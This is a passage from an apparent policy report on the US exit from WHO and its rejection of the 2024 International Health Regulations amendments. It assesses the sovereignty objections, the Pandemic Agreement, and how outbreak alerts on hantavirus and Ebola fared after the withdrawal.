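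No statement by WHO or the American government seems to settle whether the regulations still bind the United States after its withdrawal. HHS said the amendments would bind the country "regardless" of its withdrawal, which fits the view that the regulations outlast membership. But HHS may only have meant that the amendments would take effect before the exit did. KFF said in 2024 that a withdrawal "may impact" American participation in the regulations, without saying how. KFF's later overview, *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization*, counts the United States as a former member, but that does not show whether the regulations still apply. The UN depositary's list does not show this either, although Just Security reported in early 2026 that it still named the United States as a party to WHO's Constitution.

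The table summarises the position.

| | If the United States is still a WHO member | If it left in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 text, with the 2014 and 2022 changes | Binding | Probably binding, but disputed ground |
| 2024 amendments | Not binding | Not binding |
| Way out of the regulations | None provided | Probably six months' notice |

### The other states that said no

By November 2025, WHO had recorded rejections of the 2024 amendments from eleven countries, including Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States. The other seven (Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines) did not object to the content. They needed more time to get the amendments through their domestic procedures, and rejected them to keep them from taking effect before then. Germany said that it "greatly regrets" having to do so. The shorter deadline probably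 made such rejections more common.

The other four seem to have acted for political reasons. Israel's note refers only to "the continuation of the current circumstances" and leaves open the option of accepting later. Italy's health minister gave no reason in his letter, but C-Fam's *U.S. Rejects International Health Regulations Championed by Biden, With Italy and Israel* reports that the deputy foreign minister, Edmondo Cirielli, called it "absurd and dangerous" to cede parts of Italy's healthcare sovereignty to WHO. C-Fam is an advocacy group that supports the rejections.

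Some states responded less drastically. France, Ireland, South Africa and several others accepted the amendments but asked for up to a year more to adapt their laws. Switzerland accepted them with a reservation on misinformation, citing freedom of expression and of the press. The Holy See entered reservations on the financial mechanism and dispute settlement. China accepted all the amendments in August 2025 and named its disease control agency as both national authority and focal point.

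As a result, different states are now bound by different versions of the regulations. Most of the 197 parties (Palestine joined in December 2025) are bound by the fully amended text, while the United States and most of the other states that rejected the 2024 amendments are bound by the text as it stood after 2022. The Netherlands had also rejected the 2022 changes, so it is bound by an older version. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected the 2022 changes too, which left them on the old, longer timetable, under which the 2024 amendments were not due to take effect for them until September 2026.

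This matters little for outbreak alerts, because the central duty is the same in every version. A cluster of unexplained pneumonia requires the same assessment and 24-hour notice in Chicago as in Shanghai. Declaring a pandemic emergency would create some legal complications, since the rejecting states have not accepted that category. But every pandemic emergency is also an ordinary international emergency, which the older text already covers.

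The differences are larger during an emergency. The new provisions do not require the United States to help WHO improve access to vaccines and medicines, or to make the terms of its research agreements available, though it can do both voluntarily.

The United States has probably also given up a say in how the new bodies work. The implementation committee is open to all parties, but presumably not to those that rejected the article creating it. Its first meeting, scheduled for 31 August to 2 September 2026 in Geneva, was to settle the rules for the committee and the financial mechanism. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), in *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight*, complained that the draft rules gave governments too little control over how WHO's staff carry out the regulations. The United States might well have agreed, but its rejection left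 it poorly placed to argue for changes.

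## Do the sovereignty objections hold up?

Some of the sovereignty objections are partly right. The best-known one, that WHO could order lockdowns and travel bans, is false. But new health rules can bind the United States without a vote in Congress, and WHO's advice can pressure governments even though they are free to ignore it. Few of the objections concern the duty to report outbreaks. The one that concerns it most directly is that the duty is too weak, a complaint based on China's conduct early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

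### What Kennedy, Rubio and their allies argued

The US government gave no reasons in its rejection notice, so its official case rests on what it published alongside the notice. In a joint statement that HHS released on 18 July 2025, Kennedy and Rubio argued that the amendments greatly expanded WHO's authority and would give its directives "undue influence" on American health policy. They called the wording vague and warned that it could lead to responses focused on political ideas such as solidarity rather than fast action. They objected to WHO promoting "equitable access" to medical goods, feared that countries would control health information in ways that stifle scientific debate, and claimed that the amendments force countries to adopt digital health documents. They also thought the amendments did too little about political influence on WHO, above all from China.

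In a press release the same day, HHS went further, claiming that WHO would be able to order global lockdowns, travel restrictions "or any other measures it sees fit". Several Republican members of Congress supported HHS. Senator Ron Johnson warned of school closures and vaccine mandates, and pointed to his bill, which the House of Representatives had passed in 2024, to require Senate approval for any WHO pandemic treaty. Congressman Tom Tiffany objected to "unelected globalists" dictating health policy. In August 2024, 26 Republican governors had already announced that they would not comply with the pandemic treaty that WHO's members were negotiating.

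The best version of the sovereignty objection doesn't depend on WHO being able to give governments orders. American diplomats agree in Geneva to loosely worded rules, which bind the country unless its government objects within a few months. An official whom no American elected then declares an emergency, and his recommendations give politicians at home a reason, or an excuse, for restrictions that a legislature might never have passed. Kennedy came close to this version in a video message. He conceded that many of the amendments were worded as non-binding, but said that many countries would find them hard to resist in practice.

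### Could WHO order a lockdown?

The sovereignty objections do not hold up. The regulations define WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice, and the 2024 amendments did not change that. FactCheck.org asked three specialists in global health law about the claim that WHO could give states orders, and all three rejected it (*RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations*, 2025). One of them, Ayelet Berman of the National University of Singapore, explained that the Director-General can declare an emergency, or now a pandemic emergency, and then issue recommendations, but states have no legal duty to follow them. HHS did not reply when FactCheck.org asked which provision would let WHO give orders.

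The regulations do restrict what a state may do in an emergency, but they restrict extra measures such as border closures, which is the opposite of what Kennedy described. Under Article 43, a state may go beyond WHO's advice, but it must give WHO its public-health reasons if its extra measures significantly disrupt international travel or trade. Gian Luca Burci, the former WHO legal counsel, pointed out that several states went beyond WHO's advice during COVID-19, imposing total border closures and mass lockdowns that it was not recommending.

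The claim about digital documents is also wrong. Berman told FactCheck.org that the amended annex allows digital vaccination certificates but lets states keep using paper. She also could not find any provision for the global health IDs and central medical database that Kennedy warned of in his video.

### Pressure without orders

Berman did think the administration's worry about informal pressure might be reasonable. She said a government that ignores WHO's recommendations can face international scrutiny and political backlash, so the recommendations may shape both what governments do and how people judge them. Burci likewise said WHO expects governments to take its advice seriously and do no less than it recommends.

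A poor state that needs WHO's help during an outbreak has strong reasons to follow WHO's advice. The United States has less reason to, and it has ignored that advice before. When WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, it recommended against travel restrictions. The next day, Trump announced that the United States would bar most foreign travellers who had recently been in China.

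Pressure can also come from within the United States. Governors can cite WHO to justify closing schools, and those who keep them open may have to explain why. But the decision stays with officials who answer to American voters and courts. The federalism reservation the United States attached to the 2005 regulations gives the states some further protection.

The complaint about vague wording has some merit too. According to Phelan and Gostin, equity and solidarity are now principles for interpreting and carrying out the regulations, so they could in theory affect how states read the more precise duties. Neither word has a settled meaning. Still, no court can impose a broad reading of the regulations on a state that has not agreed to arbitration. The vagueness will probably lead to more argument at the World Health Assembly, which is a much less serious problem than losing control of health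 policy.

### Health information and free speech

The 2024 amendments require each state to build the capacity to communicate with the public about health risks, including by addressing misinformation and disinformation. Kennedy said this opens the door to the "narrative management, propaganda, and censorship" that he saw during the pandemic.

The amendments do not require a state to remove or punish speech. A health ministry can address a false rumour by publishing better information. In the United States, the First Amendment would restrict anything more forceful, and no international rule of this kind can override it.

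However, the amendments do not define misinformation or specify who decides what counts. Health authorities can be wrong, as WHO was in March 2020 when it stated flatly that COVID-19 was not airborne. A government that already wants to silence its critics could describe censorship as one of the capacities it is supposed to build. This risk is greater in countries with weak protection for speech than in the United States, but the objection to the drafting is fair.

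This concern is a weak reason to reject the whole package, though. Switzerland shared it and entered a reservation on that one point. The United States could have tried to do the same.

### Rules that bind by silence

The objection to the opt-out rule accurately describes the law. Amendments to the regulations bind the United States unless its government rejects them in time, and the Senate has no vote. The Biden administration supported the 2024 amendments. If it had still been in office in July 2025, it could have let them become binding without taking any action.

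One reply is that Congress agreed to this procedure when it approved American membership in 1948. Articles 21 and 22 were already in WHO's Constitution, and they apply only to a short list of subjects. But agreeing to the procedure did not mean agreeing to every rule later made under it. The 1951 regulations dealt mainly with quarantine, while the amended ones also cover health financing and access to medicines.

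The ten-month deadline makes the problem worse for WHO's supporters as well as its opponents. Germany and six other countries accepted the content of the amendments but rejected them because they could not complete their domestic procedures in time. Critics are therefore right that the deadline gives legislatures too little time.

The American rejection shows that the opt-out safeguard works. One short letter kept the amendments from binding the country, and other states could not overrule it. The procedure gives Congress no role, but Congress could probably create one, for instance by requiring the president to consult it before the deadline. Senator Johnson's bill addresses the pandemic treaty instead. A country cannot become bound by that treaty through silence, but a president might try to join it by executive agreement, without the two-thirds Senate vote that the US Constitution requires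 for treaties.

### Who holds WHO to account?

Kennedy and Rubio also complained about "unelected global actors". WHO's member states elect the Director-General, so he is accountable to governments, but only loosely. He can declare an emergency without a consensus in his Emergency Committee, as Tedros did over mpox in July 2022. States have no procedure for overturning a declaration, though they can ignore the recommendations that come with it.

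The amendments do little about this. Their new implementation committee is mainly meant to help governments carry out the regulations, not to review WHO's decisions. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar, who want more sharing of medical goods, criticised the committee's draft rules on similar grounds, so the concern is not confined to American conservatives.

HHS's claim that the Assembly adopted the amendments through a "rushed process" is mostly wrong. According to Think Global Health, the working group held eight negotiating sessions, and the United States was a key party to the talks. But the last stage was hurried, and the public had only days to comment on the final wording after having years to comment on the general direction. Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows these talks for developing countries, reported that the working group had not reached full consensus when the 2024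 Assembly opened, so a drafting group continued the negotiations during the meeting.

### China and the first weeks of COVID-19

The critics' best evidence against the existing system comes from Wuhan. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia from a notice on the city health commission's website, not from a report by the national government. WHO asked for verification on 1 January. Chinese officials replied on 3 January, later than the 24 hours the regulations allow.

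The Associated Press reported in June 2020 that several Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by early January, but that the authorities held it back for more than a week. A team in Shanghai made the sequence public on 11 January without permission. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

WHO itself handled parts of the outbreak poorly. It publicly praised China's openness while its officials complained privately that China was giving them too little information, according to recordings obtained by the Associated Press. WHO's Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether to declare an emergency, and Tedros did not declare one until 30 January. An independent panel that WHO set up to review the pandemic concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January.

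So Kennedy and Rubio had grounds for saying that China could influence WHO. WHO's public praise of China may have been tactical, since WHO cannot compel governments to share information and has to stay on good terms with them. Even so, other governments heard that China was being open when WHO's own staff doubted it.

Kennedy blamed WHO for not enforcing the regulations against China, while also accusing it of having too much power. Lawrence Gostin told FactCheck.org that Kennedy "can't have it both ways", but a government can consistently want WHO to have strong powers to obtain information and no power over how countries respond to it. The American proposals of 2022 tended toward this position, with clearer and faster steps for detecting and reporting outbreaks.

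Rejecting the amendments did not bring WHO any closer to having the power to compel fuller reporting. WHO could not force China to report more fully in 2020, and it still cannot under the amended text. But the amendments do encourage WHO to share what it knows when a government refuses its help, and China has accepted them. By rejecting them, the United States kept an older text that is slightly weaker on the point it complains about.

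### Does "equitable access" redistribute medical goods?

The sovereignty objection hardly holds up on access to health products, because the amended regulations require states to support WHO's work in this area only as far as their own laws and resources allow. *Equity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024), a research paper from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, concludes that WHO has limited authority over such access.

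The draft amendments disappointed campaigners for redistribution. In May 2024, the People's Health Movement's *Working Group on Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) complained that phrases such as "to the extent possible" had weakened the draft, and that the negotiators had failed in their task of making the regulations fairer. This disappointment suggests that the amendments did not give WHO a claim on American vaccines, which the group would presumably have welcomed.

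Kennedy and Rubio could still object to what the regulations might lead to. Once equity is a principle of the regulations, developing countries will cite it when they ask for firmer commitments, and the Pandemic Agreement shows what those might look like.

### The Pandemic Agreement

The Pandemic Agreement protects sovereignty more explicitly than any other text in this dispute. Under Article 22 ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025), WHO's staff and Director-General do not have "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies. The negotiators evidently had popular claims about WHO in mind, because the article lists examples of what WHO may not require, including travel bans, vaccination mandates and lockdowns.

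In the resolution adopting the agreement, published with the text in WHO (2025), the Assembly also recognised that each state may consider the agreement under its own constitutional procedures. A state that joins may make reservations compatible with the agreement's purpose. Unlike WHO's Constitution, the agreement has an exit clause, under which a state may, after two years, leave on a year's notice.

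One provision comes close to what critics fear. The parties may decide that new procedural, scientific, technical or administrative annexes take effect for every party that does not refuse them within six months. Silence again counts as consent, but only for states that have already chosen to join.

The United States took part in the negotiations under Biden but left in January 2025, when Trump's executive order told the Secretary of State to stop negotiating. The other states finished without it. In a committee vote on 19 May 2025, 124 states supported the agreement, none opposed it and 11 abstained; the United States did not vote. The full Assembly adopted the agreement the next day. The abstainers included Italy, Israel, Russia, Iran and Poland. According to Third World Network (2025), some had not completed their domestic procedures or wanted to see the missing annex first, while others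 disliked the content.

### Samples in exchange for vaccines

Under the missing annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return would get some of the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies develop from them. Negotiators call this system Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing, or PABS.

Article 12 of the agreement already sets out the main terms for a pandemic emergency. Each participating manufacturer would sign a contract with WHO and aim to provide it with 20% of its relevant vaccines, medicines and tests as they are produced. It would donate at least half of that, or 10% of production, and reserve the rest for WHO at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the products according to health risk and need.

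This is redistribution, and a government may reasonably oppose it. An American official could argue that in a pandemic, the first doses from American factories should go to Americans, especially if taxpayers funded the research. The counterargument is that companies need a sample or sequence of a new virus to make a vaccine against it, so they would get something valuable in return. This is a disagreement about policy. A state can avoid the commitment by not joining, although its companies might still choose to sign contracts with WHO.

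The details have delayed the whole agreement. The annex was due at the May 2026 Assembly, but the negotiators had not finished, and Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’* reported that all member states backed an extension. In September the negotiators were still working on basic questions, including the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential, the choice of laboratories and databases, and the make-up of an advisory group (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

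Developing countries insist that nobody should get access to samples without a firm commitment to share the benefits. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes an African proposal under which countries or regions would keep control of samples and data. To use them, a manufacturer would have to accept a data agreement with the country or region and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Some negotiators doubt the value of such controls because companies may be able to get a pathogen's genetic sequence elsewhere. Pakistan, speaking for its region, replied that countries will share faster if they can trace what happens to their data and see what they get in return.

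Another two weeks of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a deal. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that the Brazilian co-chair saw considerable progress on access and benefits. Negotiators will hold further rounds in January, February and March, and aim to finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly.

The agreement that critics in Congress and the states describe as a threat to American sovereignty does not yet bind any country. It needs 60 ratifications and has none, because states cannot sign or ratify it until the Assembly adopts the annex.

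### The UN declaration of autumn 2026

The United States has also opposed a text that would not be legally binding. On 25 September 2026, governments met at the UN General Assembly to discuss pandemic preparedness and were supposed to approve a political declaration by consensus. According to ABC News' *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness* (2026), an Associated Press report, the draft called for more funding, better laboratories and wider access to medicines and vaccines. The draft also covered health misinformation, gender equality and access to family planning.

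The United States objected to what it called "divisive ideologies" and to mentions of the unfinished PABS annex. It had earlier asked to remove references to equity and to universal sexual and reproductive health care, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, EU reject UN declaration promising international collaboration in face of another pandemic*. Other critics included the European Union, which wanted more accountability for how the money is spent, and Germany, which wanted more emphasis on prevention.

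The declaration went to a vote on 12 October because there was no consensus. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026), a UN News report, reports 153 votes in favour and three against, with New Zealand and Paraguay abstaining. The three votes against came from the United States, Argentina and Israel, which had all rejected the 2024 amendments.

The declaration is not binding, so fear of losing legal control cannot explain the American vote. The administration also dislikes the content of these texts, especially on equity and reproductive health, and would probably dislike it no matter how carefully the drafters protected sovereignty. None of its reported objections concerned countries warning each other about outbreaks.

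### Objections to alerts and objections to what follows

Most of the American objections to the regulations also concern what governments and WHO do after an alert, not the alert itself.

| Objection | What it is aimed at | Does it hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| WHO could order lockdowns or travel bans | Measures after an alert | No |
| Vague terms and WHO's advice put pressure on domestic policy | Measures after an alert | Partly, but states still decide |
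| Rules on health information threaten free speech | Mostly public communication after an alert | Partly, because the wording is open to abuse |
| "Equitable access" redistributes medical goods | Measures after an alert | Barely for the regulations, more so for the Pandemic Agreement |
| WHO's leaders answer to nobody | Emergency declarations and advice | Partly |
| Rules bind by silence, without a Senate vote | How states make any rule, including one on alerts | Yes, though a government can opt out |
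| WHO is too open to Chinese influence | Alerts and how WHO handles them | Largely, but it is a case for stronger reporting |

The clearest American objection to sharing alerts is the exception the United States claimed for its armed forces when it accepted the 2005 regulations, long before this dispute. The George W. Bush administration took that position, and later administrations of both parties kept it.

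Alerts and later measures are not entirely separate. Pakistan's argument about samples also applies to warnings, because a country has more reason to report an outbreak if it expects help and medicines afterward. A system that only passed on alerts would avoid most of the American objections, but it would offer less to the countries whose warnings the United States most needs.

The United States objected mainly to WHO's advice, spending and politics, but leaving WHO also meant leaving the organisation that runs international health alerts. If an AI notification regime also tried to direct governments' responses, it could lose a member in the same way. A regime limited to alerts would be easier to defend in Washington, although American officials have also rejected global governance of AI more generally.

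## What happened to outbreak alerts after the United States left?

The United States and WHO have continued to exchange outbreak warnings. Since the declared exit in January 2026, American officials have reported at least one domestic case to WHO and have kept receiving its information about outbreaks abroad. The greater damage is that WHO has lost money and staff, and American officials seem to have lost some of the informal contacts that used to tell them of trouble early. But this record covers less than a year, and neither of the outbreaks that tested the system in May 2026 began in the United States, so nobody has yet seen what Washington would do if a warning were likely to hurt the country.

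### Does the United States still report its own cases?

On 2 May 2026, the United States notified WHO that a young person in Nebraska had caught a flu virus that normally circulates in pigs. According to WHO's *Influenza at the human-animal interface* (2026), the patient fell mildly ill in early April and recovered. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public-health agency, identified the virus as A(H1N2)v from a sample taken for routine surveillance. Local investigators found no contact with pigs, so the patient may have caught it from another person.

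The duty to report such infections applies even if the patient has no symptoms. WHO does not give the date of CDC's result, so it is hard to say whether the notice met the 24-hour limit, but it was probably quick. Nebraska's health department says it reported to CDC in May, so WHO knew within two days of that report (Nebraska DHHS, 2026).

One notice is weak evidence, but the United States may have had little else to report. *Overseas Emerging Respiratory Virus Intelligence* (2026), from the New Zealand public-health institute PHF Science, lists no human cases of H5 bird flu in the United States between January and 28 May 2026. The WHO flu summary for the first two months after the exit, also titled *Influenza at the human-animal interface* (2026), lists no American cases of any kind. These lists cover only flu, and WHO initially keeps much of what states tell it confidential, so the United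 States may have sent other notices.

Communication seems to have been worse at the start of the withdrawal. DairyNews' *United States Fails to Report Avian Flu Cases to the UN* reports that in early 2025, just after a second strain of bird flu turned up in Nevada's dairy cattle, a WHO spokesman complained that the loss of the usual channels was causing problems. By November the channels were working again. Washington State announced on 14 November 2025 that a resident had caught H5N5, a bird flu virus never before found in a human. WHO's *Avian Influenza A(H5N5)* (2025) reports that WHO learned of the case the next day, five days before CDC verified the strain by sequencing.

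The United States kept sending notices to WHO after it had denounced the organization, stopped paying it and declared that it had left. This is probably the most important evidence in the episode for the comparison with AI. But the notices carried little risk for the United States, since no government was likely to ban American travellers over one mild case in Nebraska. An outbreak that threatened American exports or embarrassed the administration would be a harder test, and there has not been one since the exit.

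The status of American work on flu viruses from other countries is less clear. In January 2026 the Infectious Diseases Society of America warned that the United States would drop out of WHO's flu surveillance network, whose laboratories share the data and samples used to design each year's vaccine (CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*). In its spring summary, WHO still called CDC a WHO Collaborating Centre and described CDC's analysis of a virus from a Brazilian child. But Brazil had sequenced that virus by October 2025, so CDC may have analyzed it before the United States left.

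### Hantavirus on the MV Hondius

The MV Hondius, a Dutch-flagged cruise ship, left Argentina on 1 April 2026 with 147 people from 23 countries and sailed through the South Atlantic, stopping at several remote islands. Some people on board fell ill with what turned out to be Andes virus. People usually catch hantaviruses from rodents, and Andes virus is the only one known to spread from person to person. CDC's *2026 Multi-country Hantavirus Cluster Linked to Cruise Ship* (2026) estimates that about 38% of patients with severe respiratory symptoms die.

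| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6–28 April | The first seven known patients fall ill |
| 2 May | The UK focal point notifies WHO of severe respiratory illness on the ship |
| 4 May | WHO counts seven cases, two of them confirmed, and three deaths |
| 6 May | WHO identifies Andes virus; Swiss officials find a case in Zurich |
| 7 May | CDC sends a team to the Canary Islands to meet the ship |
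| 8 May | CDC alerts American doctors and health departments; the count is eight cases |
| 10 May | The ship reaches Tenerife |
| 13 May | The count is 11 cases, including an inconclusive one in the United States |
| 2 July | WHO reports a final count of 13 cases and three deaths |

The early figures come from EMPHNET's *Hantavirus cluster linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-country* (2026), a copy of WHO's first report. The final figures come from WHO (2026).

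The alert worked much as the regulations intend. After receiving the British notice, WHO told 12 countries that their nationals had left the ship earlier, at Saint Helena. WHO's *How a little-known virus on a cruise ship put the world's health* (2026) credits this warning with helping authorities find the Zurich case. Health authorities eventually followed up contacts in 33 countries and territories, and everyone who caught the virus had been on the ship.

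WHO does not name the 12 countries, but the United States was probably one of them. About seven Americans had left the ship in April, according to Associated Press (2026), and another 17 were still on board. In its alert of 8 May, CDC also relied on WHO for the date of the first notice, the identity of the virus and the number of cases.

The United States also sent information to WHO. WHO officials told the Associated Press that CDC was sharing technical information, and *UN health agency chief says hantavirus outbreak shows why US should rejoin* (Paun, Friedman and Gardner, 2026) reported that the United States and WHO were working together despite the withdrawal. WHO's *Hantavirus cluster linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-country* (2026) included an American patient in its 13 May count, and WHO presumably got that test result from American officials. Argentina, which had also announced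 that it was leaving WHO, supplied laboratory materials that WHO distributed to other countries.

The American role in the response had changed. When COVID-19 broke out on the cruise ship Diamond Princess in 2020, CDC sent staff to the port in Japan, shared genetic data and held public briefings. This time CDC held no early news conference and did not alert doctors until six days after the British notice. Lawrence Gostin said CDC was "not even a player". Leaving WHO can explain only some of this, because the administration had also laid off thousands of CDC staff, including members of its ship sanitation programme, and had at times restricted its scientists from talking to foreign counterparts.

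The United States therefore got the warning but contributed less than it used to. This did little harm because hantavirus does not spread easily.

### Ebola in Congo and Uganda

The Ebola outbreak was a harder test. It began in Ituri, a mining province in the northeast of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and had reached Uganda by the time officials announced it. The virus was Bundibugyo, a rare species of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment.

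| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March or early April | Likely first infections, by later estimates |
| 24 April | The first known patient, a health worker in the city of Bunia, falls ill |
| 5 May | WHO hears of an unknown illness with many deaths in the Mongbwalu area |
| 14 May | A laboratory in Kinshasa tests 13 blood samples; CDC learns of the outbreak |
| 15 May | The laboratory confirms Bundibugyo virus in eight samples, and officials announce the outbreak |
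| 17 May | WHO declares an international emergency |
| 6 June | The two countries have 534 confirmed cases, including 93 deaths |

WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the dates of the alert and the tests, as well as the June figures. Michigan Public's *This Ebola outbreak raises questions about when it all began* (2026) quotes CDC official Satish Pillai on the date the agency heard about the outbreak.

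There is only weak evidence that leaving WHO delayed the United States' warning of the outbreak, which would be the clearest harm the exit had done to American health security. On 5 May, nine days before CDC heard, WHO knew of unexplained deaths in a remote area but did not know that Ebola was the cause. CDC heard on 14 May, the day the laboratory in Kinshasa tested the samples and a day before anyone had confirmed the virus. Evidence that the exit caused a delay would have to include a comparable country inside WHO that heard before 14 May, and none of the published timelines mentions one.

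The date CDC learned of the outbreak still surprised people who know the agency well. Demetre Daskalakis, a former senior CDC official, said the agency used to be "the first or second call" in such cases, and found it odd that a couple of hundred people could fall ill before it knew. CDC had 25 to 30 of its own staff in Congo and did not need WHO to learn what was happening there. Its staff may have had fewer local contacts than before, or the Congolese officials they dealt with may not have known about the outbreak either. Pillai blamed the difficult conditions in Ituri.

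### Why did it take so long to find?

When officials announced the Bundibugyo outbreak, they already suspected 246 cases and 65 deaths. Think Global Health (2026) compared it with five earlier Ebola outbreaks and found that none had been as large when announced. The West African epidemic of 2014–2016, the worst on record, was about a fifth the size at that point. The virus had clearly been spreading unnoticed for weeks.

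The rare strain explains part of the delay. Its genes differ by about 30% from those of the species behind most outbreaks, and the Ebola tests most widely available in Congo do not reliably detect it. Samples had to travel from Ituri to Kinshasa, through a region with armed conflict and poor roads. *A New Ebola Outbreak Spreads Through Conflict and a Weak U.S. Response* (Gavin, 2026) reports that nearly a million people in the province are displaced. Many Congolese also distrust both their own authorities and outsiders.

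Cuts in American aid probably contributed to the delay as well. The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which the administration closed in 2025, had staff across Congo who picked up news of unusual illness, and aid workers in conflict zones often did the same informally. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former USAID official who now heads Refugees International, said humanitarian funding in Congo had fallen from more than $900 million to $179 million in a year, but conceded that it was hard to say for certain whether the cuts had caused the delay. The State Department denied that the changes at USAID had harmed its ability to respond to Ebola.

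The aid cuts and the exit from WHO were separate decisions, though the same administration made both in the same period. If the United States had closed USAID but stayed in WHO, it would still have lost the same people in Ituri. The exit could have delayed detection mainly by leaving WHO with less money and fewer staff, and Konyndyk says WHO's emergency division has shrunk. Even so, WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) describes response teams going to the affected areas to investigate after the alert. The strain, the conflict and the loss of aid workers better explain why WHO heard nothing in the weeks before 5 May.

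### Was WHO late?

Secretary Rubio accused WHO of being late, much as HHS had over COVID-19. Think Global Health notes that other critics also fault WHO for sharing what it knew too slowly. WHO officials have said they waited for confirmatory tests before announcing the outbreak.

The critics have a point, because the deaths of four health workers in Mongbwalu within four days were serious and unusual enough to require a notice, even without a known cause. A confidential message from WHO in the first week of May, saying only that health workers in Ituri were dying of an unknown cause, would have let other governments prepare. The published accounts do not mention such a message.

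But WHO could have saved ten days at most. If the outbreak began around 1 April, as CDC estimated, it had been spreading for about five weeks before WHO heard of it. WHO declared an international emergency two days after the laboratory confirmed the virus, far faster than in the Ebola outbreaks of 2014–2016 and 2018–2020.

This complaint is also awkward coming from the American government. Earlier warning would require more epidemiologists in places like Ituri and a WHO confident enough to issue alerts before test results are in, and the United States has been cutting funding for both.

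### Working with WHO without funding it

Accounts differ on whether American officials could talk to WHO during the Ebola response. Gavin, a former diplomat at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that the administration had barred them from coordinating with WHO. KFF's *Is The U.S. Stepping Up In The Fight Against Ebola?* (2026) reports that some formal communications were limited, but that CDC was explicitly allowed to coordinate as needed with international organisations on the ground, including WHO staff. KFF's account is probably more accurate, because it is more specific and fits what happened over hantavirus.

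If so, the United States has worked with WHO more than its stated policy allows. In January, HHS said it would deal with WHO only in a limited way, to complete the withdrawal (AABB's *US Completes Withdrawal From WHO* (2026)). Four months later, two outbreaks had led American officials to work with WHO on matters unrelated to the withdrawal.

The US government has been stricter about withholding money from WHO. Within two days of learning of the Ebola outbreak, the State Department had found $23 million for the response in Congo and Uganda, and it later offered to fund up to 50 treatment units. It sent the money for these units through the UN's humanitarian office and showed no interest in supporting a WHO-led response. During the Congolese outbreaks of 2018–2020, the United States had been among the largest donors to WHO's emergency fund. By late May 2026, the fund had received only $5.4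 million that year from all donors, and WHO had already committed nearly $4 million to Ebola.

### What the exit cost WHO

Health Policy Watch reports that WHO cut its base budget for 2026–2027 by 21%, to $4.2 billion, and laid off nearly a quarter of its staff. It attributes both to the US withdrawal.

WHO cut about $1.1 billion, and the US departure alone could account for a cut of that size. By HHS's figures, the United States used to give WHO about $680 million a year, or nearly $1.4 billion over a two-year budget. Other rich countries have also reduced their aid, so the United States is not responsible for every lost post.

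WHO's early-warning service has survived so far. In 2025, the year US funding stopped, its analysts screened 224,000 pieces of information from governments and the press and identified 116 major health events, 70 of which needed an immediate response from WHO. The service costs little compared with sending doctors and supplies, so WHO would presumably be slow to cut it. A smaller WHO would therefore probably still hear of most outbreaks, but it would have less to offer the countries that report them. That might in time give poorer countries less reason to report promptly.

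### One agreement at a time

The administration's main substitute for WHO is a set of agreements with individual countries. In its September 2025 global health strategy, it promised a surveillance system, built on "bilateral relationships with countries", that could detect an outbreak within seven days. Under these agreements, partner countries continue to receive health aid and give the United States immediate access to outbreak information.

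By February 2026 the United States had signed memorandums with 16 countries, all in Africa. Cullinan (2026), in *WHO Welcomes US States to its Global Disease Outbreaks Network*, points out that the choice of countries did not seem to be based on disease risk. A European Commission study ranks Latin America as the region where epidemics are most likely to start, and COVID-19 came from China, which is unlikely to sign. By May there were roughly 30 agreements, still less than a sixth of the number of states bound by the health regulations.

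The Ebola outbreak struck two countries that had signed health agreements with the United States, Uganda in December 2025 and Congo in February 2026. Both agreements treat disease surveillance as a priority. Yet three weeks passed between the first known case and the announcement, and CDC heard only a day before the public did. This delay isn't enough reason to dismiss the whole approach, since the Congolese agreement was three months old and nobody else had identified the virus either. But the United States cannot use an agreement to get information that the partner government doesn't have. According to KFF, the two countries are also due to get 27% less American health funding over the next five years than over the last five, which will probably make it harder for them to find outbreaks quickly.

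The hantavirus cluster shows a different weakness of relying on separate agreements between countries. The ship was Dutch, Britain sent the notice, the first laboratory result came from South Africa, and the virus probably came from South America. Under the regulations, one message to WHO was enough to start warning everyone concerned. With separate agreements, the United States would have needed one with whichever country noticed first, and would then have had to contact the others itself.

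Tedros said in February that he was "not really worried" about the American agreements, because bilateral and multilateral arrangements can coexist. That may be right as long as the countries that sign them keep reporting to WHO, and nothing suggests that they have stopped. In that case, the United States is paying separately for information that its partners already have to give WHO, which passes warnings on to everyone else.

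The administration has reportedly also planned to spend $2 billion a year on its own disease surveillance, almost three times what the United States used to give WHO. Money alone would not oblige foreign governments to share what they know.

### The Pan American Health Organization

The United States has kept one formal link to the WHO system through its membership in the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which is based in Washington and serves as WHO's regional arm for 35 states in the Americas. American officials can still work with their neighbours on outbreaks through PAHO.

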